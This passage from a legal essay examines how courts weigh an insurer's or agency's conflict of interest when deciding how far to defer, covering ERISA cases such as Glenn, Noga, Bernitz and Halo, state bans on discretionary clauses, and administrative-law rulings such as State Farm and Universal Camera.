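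Frank Blankenship, a Sears store manager, had a heart attack in 2003. MetLife paid him disability benefits for a time, then stopped. The trial judge ruled for him, chiefly because MetLife both decided and paid claims, and noted that more than $510,000 was at stake. The Eleventh Circuit reversed. MetLife had relied on several independent specialists, and it had grounds to doubt Blankenship's cardiologist. The cardiologist had told MetLife that exercise brought on chest pain requiring medication, but less than two months later told a surgeon that the pain was very mild and had required no medication. The judges also thought that half a million dollars was unlikely to sway a company with annual revenues above $50 billion.

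### Safeguards that lower the weight

Soon after *Glenn*, the trade publication ThinkAdvisor advised insurers to wall off claims staff from finance staff, as the Court had suggested, and to stop paying claims reviewers bonuses linked to profits. It suggested that insurers with more safeguards would have a better chance of keeping deference.

Courts do not necessarily give the conflict more weight when an insurer offers no such evidence. In the Third Circuit's *Noga v. Fulton Financial Corporation Employee Benefit Plan* (2021), Reliance Standard did not try to show that it had such a wall or any penalty for inaccurate decisions, and the court gave the conflict neither more nor less weight than usual.

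In *Bernitz v. USAble Life* (2025), the insurer had stopped paying benefits to Steven Bernitz, a pharmaceutical executive with chronic back pain, after about five years. The First Circuit gave the conflict little weight because USAble had a separate unit for appeals, used outside vendors to choose reviewing doctors, and kept paying him during his appeal while reserving its rights. A separate appeals unit is weaker protection than the wall described in *Glenn* because both groups of reviewers work for the company that pays. Continuing to pay is better evidence of good faith because it costs the insurer money if it cannot recover the payments.

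Judges have reacted strongly when pay rewards denials. In *Armstrong v. Aetna* (1997), where Aetna paid bonuses for "claims savings", the Eighth Circuit reviewed the denial de novo. The Supreme Court later rejected changing the standard of review in response to a conflict in *Glenn*. For disability claims, a U.S. Department of Labor (2016) rule has addressed part of the problem since 2018. It requires plans to have these claims decided in a way designed to ensure that the people involved are independent and impartial. Decisions about their hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal must not be "based upon the likelihood that the individual will support the denial of benefits" (eCFR).

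The rule also covers medical and vocational experts. The department considered such protections at least as important for disability claims as for the health plans that already had them, according to United Policyholders' *Reforming Disability Claim Procedures Under ERISA*. But insurers can still decide claims they would have to pay, and the wording does not clearly cover bonuses that depend on the whole company's profits. The rule may also change what counts as a safeguard, because an insurer that merely refrains from rewarding denials is now obeying the law and arguably deserves less credit for it than in 2008.

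Outside medical review is the safeguard that appears most often in recent rulings. In *Wallace v. Hartford Life and Accident Insurance Company* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, gave the conflict "little weight" and upheld the insurer's denial. The insurer had arranged an independent examination and independent analyses of the records, and had answered the claimant's criticisms.

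The independence of these reviewers is harder to establish. Reliance Standard also used a vendor to choose doctors, and the Third Circuit suspected in *Noga* that this could make the conflict worse. The file did not show how the vendor selected doctors, how often it used the same ones, what it paid them, or what terms it had with the insurer. The First Circuit in *Bernitz* counted the use of vendors in the insurer's favor without asking these questions. A doctor who is not on the insurer's staff may still depend on it for work. *Abuse of Discretion Standard 'Tempered with Skepticism'*, a note by the law firm Burke, Williams & Sorensen on reviewing physicians with a financial conflict, reports that the Ninth Circuit has reviewed a denial more skeptically for that kind of reason.

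### Signs of bias that raise it

Claimants rarely have evidence of a history of biased denials, like First Unum's, because they normally see only their own file. The claimants in *Noga* and *Bernitz* had none. Most claimants therefore have to find signs of bias in how the insurer handled their own claims.

In 2015, Reliance Standard approved a disability claim by Leo Noga, a financial advisor with nerve damage in his legs. Over the next two years, four of its own nurses confirmed his eligibility on six occasions. Less than a month after the last review, with no new medical information, the company sent him to an outside doctor, who found that he was exaggerating his symptoms and could work. The company stopped his benefits in December 2017. On appeal, another staff nurse supported him, and a company analyst reinstated the payments on March 22, 2018. The next day, the same analyst ordered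 two more outside reviews, by doctors who read the file without seeing Noga. Both thought he could work, and the company ended his benefits again in May.

Reliance Standard pointed out that Noga's legs had improved and that he could walk up to a mile in a pool. But it had known this for over a year, and three of its nurses had taken it into account. The Third Circuit was troubled that the company consulted outside doctors at odd moments, gave no reason in the file, and saved money each time as a result. The court did not penalize consulting outside doctors as such, but it concluded that the conflict had "actually infected" the decision.

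An insurer's change of mind is not suspicious if the evidence has changed. Between January 2018 and March 2019, Bernitz's weight fell from 288 to 231 pounds, and his doctor's notes described him walking six days a week. Investigators watched him exercise at a gym, and the doctor who had earlier advised USAble that he could not work reversed his opinion. Courts also differ on what an insurer's earlier payments show. In a Virginia case described by Sessions (2026) in *Your ERISA Watch*, the judge took United of Omaha's nearly two years of payments to Michael Sramek, a portfolio manager, as evidence against bias. In Pinto's case, the earlier approval counted against the insurer because it had reversed itself on the same medical facts.

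Selective reading of the medical evidence is another sign. Reliance Standard used the physical limits that Pinto's doctor had listed to argue that she could work, while rejecting his conclusion that she could not, and the Third Circuit thought this looked self-serving. Reliance Standard also relied on a lung specialist who had assessed only her breathing, although her disability came from her heart. Similarly, in *Noga*, an endocrinologist found Noga fit to work considering only his diabetes. Both opinions may have been accurate, but neither showed whether the claimant could hold a job.

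An insurer's inconsistent positions on Social Security count against it most when both favor the insurer. MetLife's treatment of Wanda Glenn is one example. Another is Reliance Standard, which reopened Pinto's claim when the agency denied her benefits but ignored the agency's later reversal. The agency's decision is a less reliable sign of the conflict's influence when the insurer has not relied on the agency. Social Security eventually paid Blankenship about $84,000, but the Eleventh Circuit noted this in a footnote and did not count it against MetLife. The agency denied Bernitz benefits, and the First Circuit thought this had no bearing on USAble's conflict because the agency had decided his claim separately.

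### Evidence from outside the file

The rule that limits courts to the administrative record, the insurer's own file on the claim, comes from administrative law rather than the text of ERISA. As Judge Peter Phipps explained in *Noga*, courts borrowed it from the practice of reviewing a government agency's decision on the agency's own file. The Third Circuit does not apply the rule to de novo review, so an insurer there that obtains a discretionary clause gets both deference and review limited to its own file.

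The Third Circuit makes a narrow exception for evidence about whether a conflict exists and how serious it is, because the claimant may not know about the conflict and the insurer has no financial reason to disclose it. Either side may use the exception. Reliance Standard tried to add a sworn statement from its analyst, who explained that the company did not rely on a nurse for a second opinion once an independent physician had reviewed a claim. He also said the computer system had not let him delete his note reinstating Noga's benefits. The court refused to consider the statement because it explained how the company handled the claim rather than the conflict, and the company could have put the explanation in the file at the time.

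Circuits disagree about how much evidence from outside the administrator's record a judge may consider when weighing a conflict. In the Ninth Circuit, a trial judge may consider such evidence but does not have to. The Eleventh Circuit stated in *Blankenship* that review is limited to the material available to the administrator, and mentioned no exception. The First Circuit regards judges as "duty-bound" to ask what an insurer has done to insulate its decisions from the conflict, which is difficult without some evidence from the insurer.

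Even where courts allow discovery, claimants may first have to point to a problem in the file. Health Plan Law, a website on benefits cases, reported that a Pennsylvania federal judge in 2009 permitted fairly extensive discovery because the file already showed procedural irregularities. Under that approach, an insurer that makes biased decisions but keeps a file without visible defects is hard to catch. Claimants also miss opportunities to seek evidence. Noga never asked for the details of the vendor's arrangement, although the Third Circuit thought they might fall within its exception.

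A court may give the conflict no effect when the claimant brings no such evidence, as the Ninth Circuit did in *R. R. v. California Physicians' Service* (2026). Blue Shield of California had refused to pay for a teenager's stay at a residential mental health center, and neither side raised its conflict. Two of the three judges considered the conflict anyway but gave it no effect, because the family had offered no evidence that it mattered and Blue Shield had used an independent physician. With similarly little evidence, the Third Circuit had left the conflict at its ordinary weight in *Noga*. The two courts thus answered differently a question *Glenn* left open, although the Ninth Circuit's ruling is not binding precedent and Reliance Standard did not argue in *Noga* that its outside reviewers made it less biased.

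Judge Richard Paez dissented because he thought his colleagues had promised skepticism and then applied none. They upheld the denial on "any reasonable basis", a test the circuit reserves for administrators without a conflict. Four clinicians who had treated the boy had written that he needed residential care. Blue Shield's letters recommended a less intensive program without acknowledging that one such program had discharged him on his third day. The majority had a substantial answer on the medical facts, since the center's own records showed almost unanimously that the boy did not meet the criteria for admission, but it did not answer Paez's point about the discharge.

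### Whether the conflict decides cases

The conflict did not change the result in *Bernitz*, *Wallace*, *Sramek* or *R. R.*, all decided in 2025 or 2026. *R. R.* came closest, since Paez would have weighed the conflict more heavily. The conflict changed the result in *Pinto*, by the court's own account, and probably in *Noga*. Three outside doctors had concluded that Noga could work, which would often be enough to uphold a denial. If an administrator with nothing to gain had asked for those reports, their timing might have looked like caution.

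In both cases, though, the insurer had also handled the claim badly. None of these appeals courts reversed an otherwise sound denial because of a conflict, and the Eleventh Circuit overruled the one trial judge who relied chiefly on one. Claimants can also win when there is no conflict. The Ninth Circuit (2026) agreed that the insurer Cigna had none when it refused to authorize a patient's spinal disc surgery, but still reversed part of the judgment for the plan. Insurers also continue to lose under deferential review, as Reliance Standard did against an intensive care nurse in *Guy v. Reliance Standard Life Insurance Company* (2026). A conflict therefore seems to matter mainly because it makes judges less willing to excuse other defects. These few opinions cannot show how often that happens, and they leave out claims that insurers paid because they expected a court to look closely.

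Defenders of deference would say the rule should work this way. The Eleventh Circuit called a structural conflict "an unremarkable fact in today's marketplace" and warned that it did not entitle judges to impose their own view of a claim. The court also gave weight to insurers' size and reputation, as MetLife's supporters had urged in *Glenn*. If the conflict alone could overturn a denial, careful insurers would lose along with careless ones and have less reason to invest in safeguards.

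That argument is strongest against reversing a denial merely because the insurer pays the claims. It gives less reason for confidence in the denials that courts uphold, because unconscious bias may not leave signs such as a missing letter or a sudden change of mind. The file in *Bernitz* was about 8,000 pages long, and the First Circuit accepted that it could support conflicting conclusions about whether the claimant could work. USAble may well have been right, but if its financial interest had influenced how it read those pages, the court's review would probably not have revealed it.

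## When courts stop deferring

Under de novo review, a judge would have weighed the 8,000 pages in *Bernitz* afresh, and Bernitz would not have needed to show that self-interest had affected the insurer's reading of them. Under *Glenn*, an insurer's conflict of interest does not by itself entitle claimants to de novo review, but they can get it in other ways, most of which are unrelated to the insurer's motives.

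### State bans on discretionary clauses

Courts defer to an insurer when its policy contains a discretionary clause, so a state that bans the clause removes the deference before any dispute begins. By 2008 a dozen states had limited or barred these clauses in at least some kinds of insurance, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Standard Insurance Co. v. Morrison* (2009). Montana had no specific law against them, but its insurance commissioner, John Morrison, used a statute about misleading policy terms to refuse approval of any policy that contained one. Standard Insurance sued after he rejected its disability policies.

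Standard argued that ERISA preempts, or overrides, Morrison's practice. ERISA preempts state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans, but its savings clause spares state laws that regulate insurance. To qualify, a law must be directed at companies in the insurance business and must substantially affect risk pooling, in which many people's premiums cover the losses of a few. A law requiring insurers to pay their janitors twice the minimum wage would fail the second requirement.

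Standard argued that insurers pool risk when they sell policies, so rules about later claims and lawsuits do not affect risk pooling. Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain answered that the U.S. Supreme Court had taken a broader view, under which a law affects risk pooling if it limits the bargains that insurers and customers may make. People in Montana could no longer accept a discretionary clause in exchange for a cheaper policy. He also expected insurers to pay more claims once courts stopped deferring to them.

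Standard's best argument came from *Glenn*, where Justice Breyer refused to adopt a rule that would bring nearly universal de novo review. O'Scannlain replied that Breyer was developing federal judge-made law in a case with no state insurance rule, so *Glenn* did not stop states from making one. The ban also gave workers no new remedy, since they could still recover only the benefits they were owed, and de novo review was already the default under *Firestone*. He acknowledged that *Firestone* and *Glenn* together might suggest that Congress would prefer deference in many cases, and that the ban's effect on benefit plans was unclear.

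Seven months earlier, the Sixth Circuit's *American Council of Life Insurers v. Ross* (2009) had upheld a similar ban in Michigan. The court reasoned that if judges may consider a conflict after a denial, a state should be able to remove the potential conflict beforehand. This overstates what a ban does. The insurer still decides claims it would have to pay, but the ban removes the deference that makes a self-interested denial hard to overturn.

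The Sixth Circuit also suggested that judges might review de novo what a plan's terms mean but not how a settled term applies to a particular claim. On that reading, a ban would do little for Ruth Delaney, the dispatcher in the earlier hypothetical, because her dispute is about her back rather than the wording of her plan. If judges review both de novo, a ban requires the insurer to persuade the judge that its decision was right. A separate appeals unit or an outside doctor then helps the insurer only by making its evidence more convincing.

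### Plans without an insurer

State bans on discretionary clauses do not protect workers whose employer pays benefits out of its own funds. Boeing paid short-term disability benefits this way and hired Aetna to decide the claims. Yvette Williby, a Boeing supply chain specialist, stopped work in December 2012 with headaches and cognitive problems, and Aetna ended her benefits after about ten weeks. A trial judge applied California's ban, reviewed the denial de novo and ruled for her.

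In *Williby v. Aetna Life Insurance Co* (2017), the Ninth Circuit set that judgment aside. California defines insurance broadly enough to cover Boeing's plan, but ERISA's "deemer clause" forbids states from treating a benefit plan as an insurance company. The Supreme Court had held in *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990) that a state may regulate an insured plan indirectly, through its insurer, but may not regulate a plan that has no insurer. An employer with an insured plan cannot avoid a ban just by putting the clause in its own plan document. In another 2017 case involving Boeing, the Ninth Circuit applied California's ban to a document the employer had written because an insurer funded the benefits, as Mondaq reported.

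The trial judge had added that Williby would win even under deferential review, because every doctor who had treated her found cognitive impairment and Aetna had never examined her. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back anyway, because the judge had cited only a case in which the administrator had a conflict of interest. The court found that Aetna had no conflict because Boeing paid the claims. When an administrator has no conflict, a single persuasive medical opinion can be enough to uphold its denial.

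An outside administrator may still want to please the employer that hired it. The gap in protection is wider when an employer decides claims itself, as Firestone did, because the employer has the full conflict of interest and state bans don't reach it. Its workers must rely on *Glenn* or on a defect in how the employer handled the claim.

### Breaking the claims rules

Labor Department rules specify what ERISA's "full and fair review" requires. A denial letter must give specific reasons, cite the plan provisions behind them, describe any further information the claimant needs to supply, and explain how to appeal. Tiffany Halo, a Yale student, was unhappy with her eye surgery by doctors in the Yale Health Plan and had more surgery with doctors outside its network. The plan refused to cover the later surgery, and at least one of its notices gave no explanation beyond "SERVICE NOT AUTHORIZED".

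In *Halo v. Yale Health Plan*, the trial judge found that some of the notices broke the Labor Department's rules but deferred to the plan anyway because it had "substantially complied". Several courts had developed this doctrine under an older version of the rules, so that an administrator would not lose its discretion over a minor slip. The Second Circuit rejected the doctrine in 2016. Under the version of the rules issued in 2000, claimants whose plan breaks them may sue without finishing its internal appeals. That version doesn't specify how closely a judge should then review the decision, but the department explained in the preamble that such a decision should not be "entitled to any judicial deference". The department had also rejected employers' proposal for a standard of good-faith compliance.

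Chief Judge Robert Katzmann allowed one exception. A plan keeps deference if its procedures fully conform to the rules and its failure on the particular claim was inadvertent and harmless. Answering an urgent claim in 73 hours instead of 72 might qualify. The plan must prove that it meets these conditions because it is the party asking for deference. Katzmann thought losing deference was a mild consequence, since the plan would still have to pay only the claims it owes. He also let judges admit new evidence if the plan's violation had left the file inadequate, which partly addresses the problem that a conflicted party assembles its own record.

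The case for substantial compliance is that a harmless irregularity is no evidence of whether the decision was sound. The Tenth Circuit warned in 2003 against "hyper-proceduralism". Katzmann's exception answers most of this objection, though a plan may struggle to prove that an error was harmless. The *Halo* rule also has an advantage over looking for bias, because a judge can see a late or empty denial letter in the file. But courts still defer to an insurer that sends complete letters on time, even if self-interest has affected how it reads the evidence.

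The *Halo* rule depends on the Labor Department's explanation of its own regulation. That left the rule open to challenge when the Supreme Court in 2024 ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Guardian Life raised this challenge against a company co-founder with leukemia who was suing it for disability benefits. In November 2024 Judge Jennifer Rochon, a trial judge in New York, ruled that the end of *Chevron* did not call the Second Circuit's practice into question, according to Bloomberg Law's *Guardian Life Loses Loper Bright Argument in Disability Pay Suit* (2024).

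Katzmann had relied on *Auer v. Robbins* (1997) rather than *Chevron*. *Auer* concerns agencies' readings of their own regulations, and the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2019 without overruling it. The *Halo* rule could still be vulnerable under *Auer*, which applies only to ambiguous regulations. Before *Halo*, some trial judges had concluded that the regulation at issue was not ambiguous, because its silence left the usual deference in place. Wells points out that judges no longer have to accept the Labor Department's reading of ERISA, yet they still defer to a private administrator's reading of its plan.

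### Denials without an explanation

Clyde Rombach was a unionized project manager whose employer paid into a plumbers' pension fund until 2009, when he became a senior project manager, a non-union job. He later qualified for early retirement benefits, but the fund's trustees suspended them. The plan required suspension for retirees who went back to work in a "trade or craft" used in the industry. The trustees decided that his management job qualified, but they didn't explain what they took "trade or craft" to mean.

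The trial court ruled for Rombach even under deferential review, because the trustees had not addressed the differences between his old job and his new one. The Third Circuit (2025) affirmed, but it refused to defer at all because the trustees had offered only a conclusory statement (Scharr, *Third Circuit Holds No Deference Due*, 2026). The judges interpreted "trade or craft" themselves as requiring some manual or artistic skill, and they restored the pension because Rombach worked in a professional office. The opinion is nonprecedential (Mealey's, *3rd Circuit Affirms Plan Should Not Have Suspended Early Retirement Benefits*, 2025), so its authority in later cases is limited.

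The same court had explained why in 2002, in a passage that Katzmann quoted in *Halo*. Judges defer to a trustee's analysis, so they have nothing to defer to if the trustee has done none. An administrator therefore has to interpret the disputed term and explain its interpretation in the letter denying the appeal, but it does not have to choose the interpretation a judge would. If the trustees had written that "trade or craft" included managing plumbing projects, they might have kept the court's deference. Scharr thinks there is no telling whether they would then have won.

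A self-interested administrator can meet the requirement to give reasons by offering a plausible explanation. The requirement still helps the claimant, who can dispute the stated interpretation or compare it with how the trustees treated other retirees.

### One honest mistake

In *Conkright v. Frommert* (2010), the case about returning Xerox employees, the Supreme Court held that an administrator does not lose deference over a single honest mistake. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that such a mistake does not show that the administrator will use its discretion unfairly the next time. He left room for judges to stop deferring to an administrator that acts in bad faith, or that misreads the same provision so often that it appears incompetent.

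*Halo* and *Conkright* are compatible because they concern different failures. Under *Halo*, a plan that breaks the claims rules loses deference on the claim it mishandled. In *Conkright*, Xerox's administrator had misread the plan, and Roberts did not want that error to deprive the administrator of deference on a later attempt. An honest mistake is harder to recognize when the administrator or its employer benefits from it. Xerox's second method would have subtracted more from the workers' pensions than the trial judge's did, but this is weak evidence of bias, since even the workers' expert had favored some adjustment. A series of errors that all favored the payer would be stronger evidence.

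### Deference for investment decisions

In 2026 two appeals courts considered deference in suits over whether fiduciaries had managed retirement assets prudently and loyally. In the Third Circuit's *In re Quest Diagnostics ERISA Litigation*, employees of a laboratory company complained that its retirement plan had kept two underperforming investment options. The court found that the committee in charge had followed a prudent process by meeting quarterly, hiring advisers, questioning the fund managers and putting one of the options on a watch list.

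The employees also argued that the committee's investment policy statement obliged it to remove the funds. Nixon Peabody's *Third Circuit ERISA demands prudence not perfection* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether such statements are binding. The court ruled that this one gave the committee discretion through wording such as "may", and that trust law favors deferring to such judgment calls. Groom Law Group concluded that the Third Circuit now requires abuse-of-discretion review of investment decisions in general. That conclusion reads a good deal into a short passage, since the court had already examined the committee's process in detail.

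In *Rush v. GreatBanc Trust Company*, decided in July 2026, the Seventh Circuit considered the sale of Segerdahl, a printing company owned entirely by an employee stock ownership plan, which holds company shares for workers' retirement. The plan's trustee, GreatBanc, approved the sale to a private equity firm in 2016 for $265 million. Bruce Rush, a former executive, thought the company was worth more and sued on behalf of the plan's shareholders. He argued that courts should defer only when a trustee balances the interests of different groups of workers. The judges rejected that limit and held that a fiduciary's decisions should receive deference "where there is no conflict of interest".

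If a conflict ends deference altogether, this rule is stricter than *Glenn*, under which the judge still defers to a conflicted insurer but weighs the conflict. The difference is hard to justify from the rules' sources, since both courts relied on *Firestone* and trust law, and Breyer had read trust law to mean that courts defer even to a trustee with a conflict. The Seventh Circuit took its wording from its own 2006 decision, two years before *Glenn*, and did not discuss *Glenn* when it settled the standard.

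The court also did not have to decide what review a conflicted fiduciary would get, because the executives' interests matched the workers'. The executives held rights that paid more if the company sold for more. Some evidence did suggest a conflict. Chief executive Mary Lee Schneider received $4.2 million from those rights, but she also kept her job and reinvested about $1.2 million in the company after the sale. She had written that a buyer in the same industry "would likely pay more" but would put most of the workforce out of a job. The trial judge believed her explanation that she meant a hypothetical buyer that could afford the deal, and the Seventh Circuit accepted that finding.

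The rule's effect depends on what counts as a conflict. Groom Law Group describes the condition as "no actual conflict of interest", although the judges did not use the word "actual". If any financial stake counted, many employers that run their own plans would lose deference. If a stake counted only when it had influenced the decision, the rule would be closer to the one Roberts proposed in *Glenn*. Groom Law Group expects plaintiffs to allege conflicts to escape deference. These plaintiffs are better placed to prove a conflict than people with benefit claims, who usually have only the insurer's file. Rush, for example, had a three-week trial with thirteen fact witnesses, although he lost.

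A fiduciary with a conflict could pass the decision to an independent trustee. The law firm that defended the trustee GreatBanc argues in the National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Recognizes Deferential Standard of Review for Trustee and Company's Board* (2026) that courts should defer to independent trustees in every kind of sale involving such plans. Hiring advisers is not enough by itself. GreatBanc satisfied the court because it had also investigated the sale itself and held a half-day meeting at which its chief executive and advisers questioned the sale's fairness.

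### External review of health claims

Health claims can avoid the dispute over deference if someone with no stake in the outcome decides the medical question. Illinois required this when a patient's doctor and a health maintenance organization disagreed about whether treatment was medically necessary. In *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), which is unrelated to Bruce Rush's case, the Supreme Court held that ERISA did not preempt the Illinois law. The Court rejected the insurer's argument that ERISA protected deferential review, finding that the statute did not require leniency toward denials. The Ninth Circuit later relied on this reasoning to uphold Montana's ban. Justice Thomas dissented because he thought independent review by states would destroy the national uniformity that Congress wanted.

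The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended external review to most private health plans, including self-funded ones that state bans cannot reach. It exempted "grandfathered" plans, which existed before the act and have changed little since. Under the federal process, an independent review organization considers the claim de novo, and its decision binds the plan. Because the plan hires the organization, this raises the same worry as an insurer's choice of medical vendors. To reduce that risk, the rules require a self-funded plan using the process to contract with at least three organizations and rotate claims among them. They also forbid rewarding reviewers for supporting denials.

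External review thus requires the plan to give up the final decision, which no court demands of a conflicted administrator under *Glenn*. It mainly covers denials that involve medical judgment, so it may not help a patient whose plan excludes a treatment outright. Delaney and her insurer disagree about what a surgeon, a therapist and a file reviewer have concluded. An outside doctor could answer that kind of question, but external review does not cover disability benefits, so she would have to go to court.

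## Agencies and judges with a stake in their own decisions

External review deals with a conflict of interest by giving the decision to someone else. Public law sometimes does this with government officials, and courts have disqualified judges over a few dollars in fees. More often the official keeps the decision, and the court requires an explanation or defers less when the government's own money is at stake. Most federal agencies gain nothing financially from their rulings, so courts rely mainly on the duty to give reasons.

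### What an agency has to explain

In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seatbelts, which work without any action by the occupant. It estimated that they could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries a year. In 1981, under a new president and with the car industry in difficulty, it canceled the order. NHTSA had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but manufacturers now planned automatic belts for about 99 percent. Drivers could easily detach most of these belts and leave them that way. The agency concluded that it could no longer count on the order improving safety enough to justify its cost of about $1 billion. The insurer State Farm and an association of insurers sued.

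Justice Byron White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) sets out what courts expect of an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies act. Review is narrow, and judges may not substitute their own judgment. But the agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. In paraphrase, a rule is normally arbitrary if the agency:

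1. relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
2. entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
3. gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence;
4. gave an explanation too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to expertise.

NHTSA failed on the second point. If people would detach the belts, the obvious response was to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective, but its statement did not discuss that option. Lawyers defending the decision cited problems with airbags in small cars and with public opinion. The Court refused to consider these reasons because NHTSA had not given them itself. All nine justices agreed on this part.

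The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. NHTSA had evidence that automatic belts more than doubled use, for example from 34 to 84 percent in Volkswagen Rabbits. It discounted these figures because the buyers were unusual and most of the cars would not start unless the belt was fastened. White accepted that this was a judgment for the agency, but objected that it had overlooked inertia. Someone who buckles an ordinary belt has to do it again on the next trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20 and 50 percent of drivers already wore belts some of the time, so the rule might have turned many of them into regular users. An agency may act under uncertainty, but it has to explain the evidence it has and cannot simply cite "substantial uncertainty".

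Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four, thought NHTSA's explanation adequate. He also considered a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise costs and benefits within the limits Congress has set.

The duty to explain a decision does not determine the result. In 1984 Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule that again let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts. According to a later Justice Department brief, she had considered and rejected requiring airbags in every car, and an appeals court upheld her decision. Like the plumbers' pension trustees, a self-interested decider can meet this duty by writing a better explanation.

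However, an agency has to explain itself to more people than an insurer does. According to the law professor Richard Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, appeals courts require an agency to publish the data behind a proposed rule and to respond to well-supported criticism in the final rule. Critics with money and expertise, such as State Farm, can therefore test the agency's evidence before a judge sees it, whereas someone like Wanda Glenn had only her cardiologist and her lawyers.

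Pierce warns that the Supreme Court could weaken these requirements. The APA's text requires only notice, a chance to comment and a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. In 1935, the last time the Court applied the arbitrary-and-capricious test before Congress passed the APA, it upheld a regulation because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote as an appeals judge in 2008 that the duty to disclose data was inconsistent with the statute's text. Pierce hopes the Court will keep the duty to explain because without it policy would swing with every election. So far the Court has kept it, and a unanimous 2025 decision relied on the duty to explain a change of position.

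### An agency that overrules its own examiner

Some agencies hold hearings much like trials, in which an examiner hears the witnesses and writes a report. The agency's leaders may then reach a different conclusion. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Camera Corp. v. Labor Bd* (1951) concerned a company that had dismissed an employee after he testified at a hearing of the National Labor Relations Board. The Board's examiner did not think the company dismissed him because of his testimony, but the Board disagreed and ordered the company to take him back.

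By law, courts had to accept the Board's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supported them. Learned Hand, chief judge of the Second Circuit, thought a court had only two options when the Board disagreed with its examiner. It could disregard the disagreement, or it could treat the Board as wrong to depart from the examiner's findings, which would give the examiner more authority than Congress had granted. Hand's court disregarded the disagreement.

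Justice Felix Frankfurter held that the Board could disagree with its examiner, but that the evidence on its side "may be less substantial" if an impartial, experienced examiner who watched the witnesses reached the opposite conclusion. How much less depends on the case, and the examiner's report matters most when the dispute is about whom to believe. Frankfurter also held that judges must consider the evidence against the agency's finding as well as the evidence for it. When the case went back, Hand's court refused to enforce the Board's order.

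This approach helps a court review a decider whose motives it cannot see. The judge need not prove that the Board favored employees, because the examiner's report shows how someone without the Board's possible leanings assessed the same witnesses. In *Noga*, similar evidence came from Reliance Standard's own nurses, who had supported the claimant. The nurses lacked the legal protections that Congress gave examiners to keep them independent, but their support for the claimant is more convincing because their employer would have saved money if they had found against him.

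### Predictions at the frontiers of science

Courts are least willing to second-guess agencies' technical predictions. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to estimate the environmental effects of each new power plant's fuel, including the waste. It assumed that buried waste would release nothing once the repository was sealed. This was uncertain, since water could get in after an earthquake or if people dug into the site. An appeals court struck down the assumption because officials licensing individual plants could not take that uncertainty into account.

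In *Baltimore G. & E. Co. v. NRDC* (1983), decided in the same month as *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reinstated the assumption. Justice O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential".

Quoted alone, that phrase overstates how far judges should defer to an expert agency's predictions, because the Court was deferring to a cautious estimate whose weaknesses the Commission had disclosed. O'Connor first gave two other reasons for accepting the Commission's assumption. The Commission had made it for a limited purpose, which did not include choosing a disposal site or method. It had also offset a possible underestimate with a deliberate overestimate elsewhere, by assuming that the containers would corrode before the repository closed and that everything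 volatile in the fuel would escape. In addition, the Commission had disclosed the main risks, published staff studies that discussed them, and printed the separate views of two members who were unhappy with the zero figure.

The leading recent case is *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Seven Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railroads, wrote an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line. An appeals court threw out the approval because the report had not fully analyzed the extra oil drilling and refining that might follow. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that judges decide the legal question of what "detailed" means, while the agency decides the factual question of which details a given report needs. He added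 that courts should not "micromanage" the agency's choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the existing standard, modified it or announced a new one. The Court's language is certainly more favorable to agencies than *State Farm*'s. Yet Kavanaugh cited *State Farm* for the test, whether the agency's action was "reasonable and reasonably explained", and the Board had explained why it limited its review. It had no authority over oil wells or refineries, and nobody yet knew which refineries would take the oil.

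Courts do not defer to the companies that benefit from these rulings. Baltimore Gas and Electric was on the winning side in the nuclear case, but the Court deferred to the Commission's forecast about waste and gave the utility's view no special weight. Congress had given the question to the Commission, which did not sell electricity and had to publish its reasoning. In *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that carmakers had for nearly a decade "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". Congress had passed the safety law because the industry was not responsive enough to safety, so the industry's preference for an ineffective belt was no reason to drop the rule.

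A regulated firm may well know more about its product than the agency does, and agencies often depend on the firm's data. The agency therefore has reason to listen to the firm, but the firm has a stake in the outcome. If an agency simply adopted the firm's forecast, a court that deferred to the agency would in effect be deferring to the firm. The agency's duty to examine the data guards against this, but only to the extent that judges can tell the agency's own analysis from a summary of the firm's.

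### Governments that owe money

Governments sometimes have a direct financial interest. In 1962 New York and New Jersey promised bondholders of the Port Authority, which runs the region's bridges, tunnels and airports, that it would limit how much of the money securing their bonds it spent on loss-making passenger railroads. In 1974 both states repealed the promise, even for bonds already sold, because they wanted to spend more on public transport. A bank representing the bondholders sued under the clause of the Constitution that bars states from impairing contracts.

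Courts usually accept a legislature's view that a law altering private contracts is reasonable and necessary. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court declined to give "complete deference" to New York and New Jersey, which had repealed a 1962 promise to Port Authority bondholders limiting spending on passenger rail, because "the State's self-interest is at stake". Justice Harry Blackmun observed that a government can always find a use for extra money, especially if it does not have to raise taxes to get it. The Court examined the alternatives itself and found that the states could have loosened the promise without abolishing it, or taxed gasoline or parking to pay for trains. It held the repeal unconstitutional for that reason and because the need for public transport was already well known when the states made the promise.

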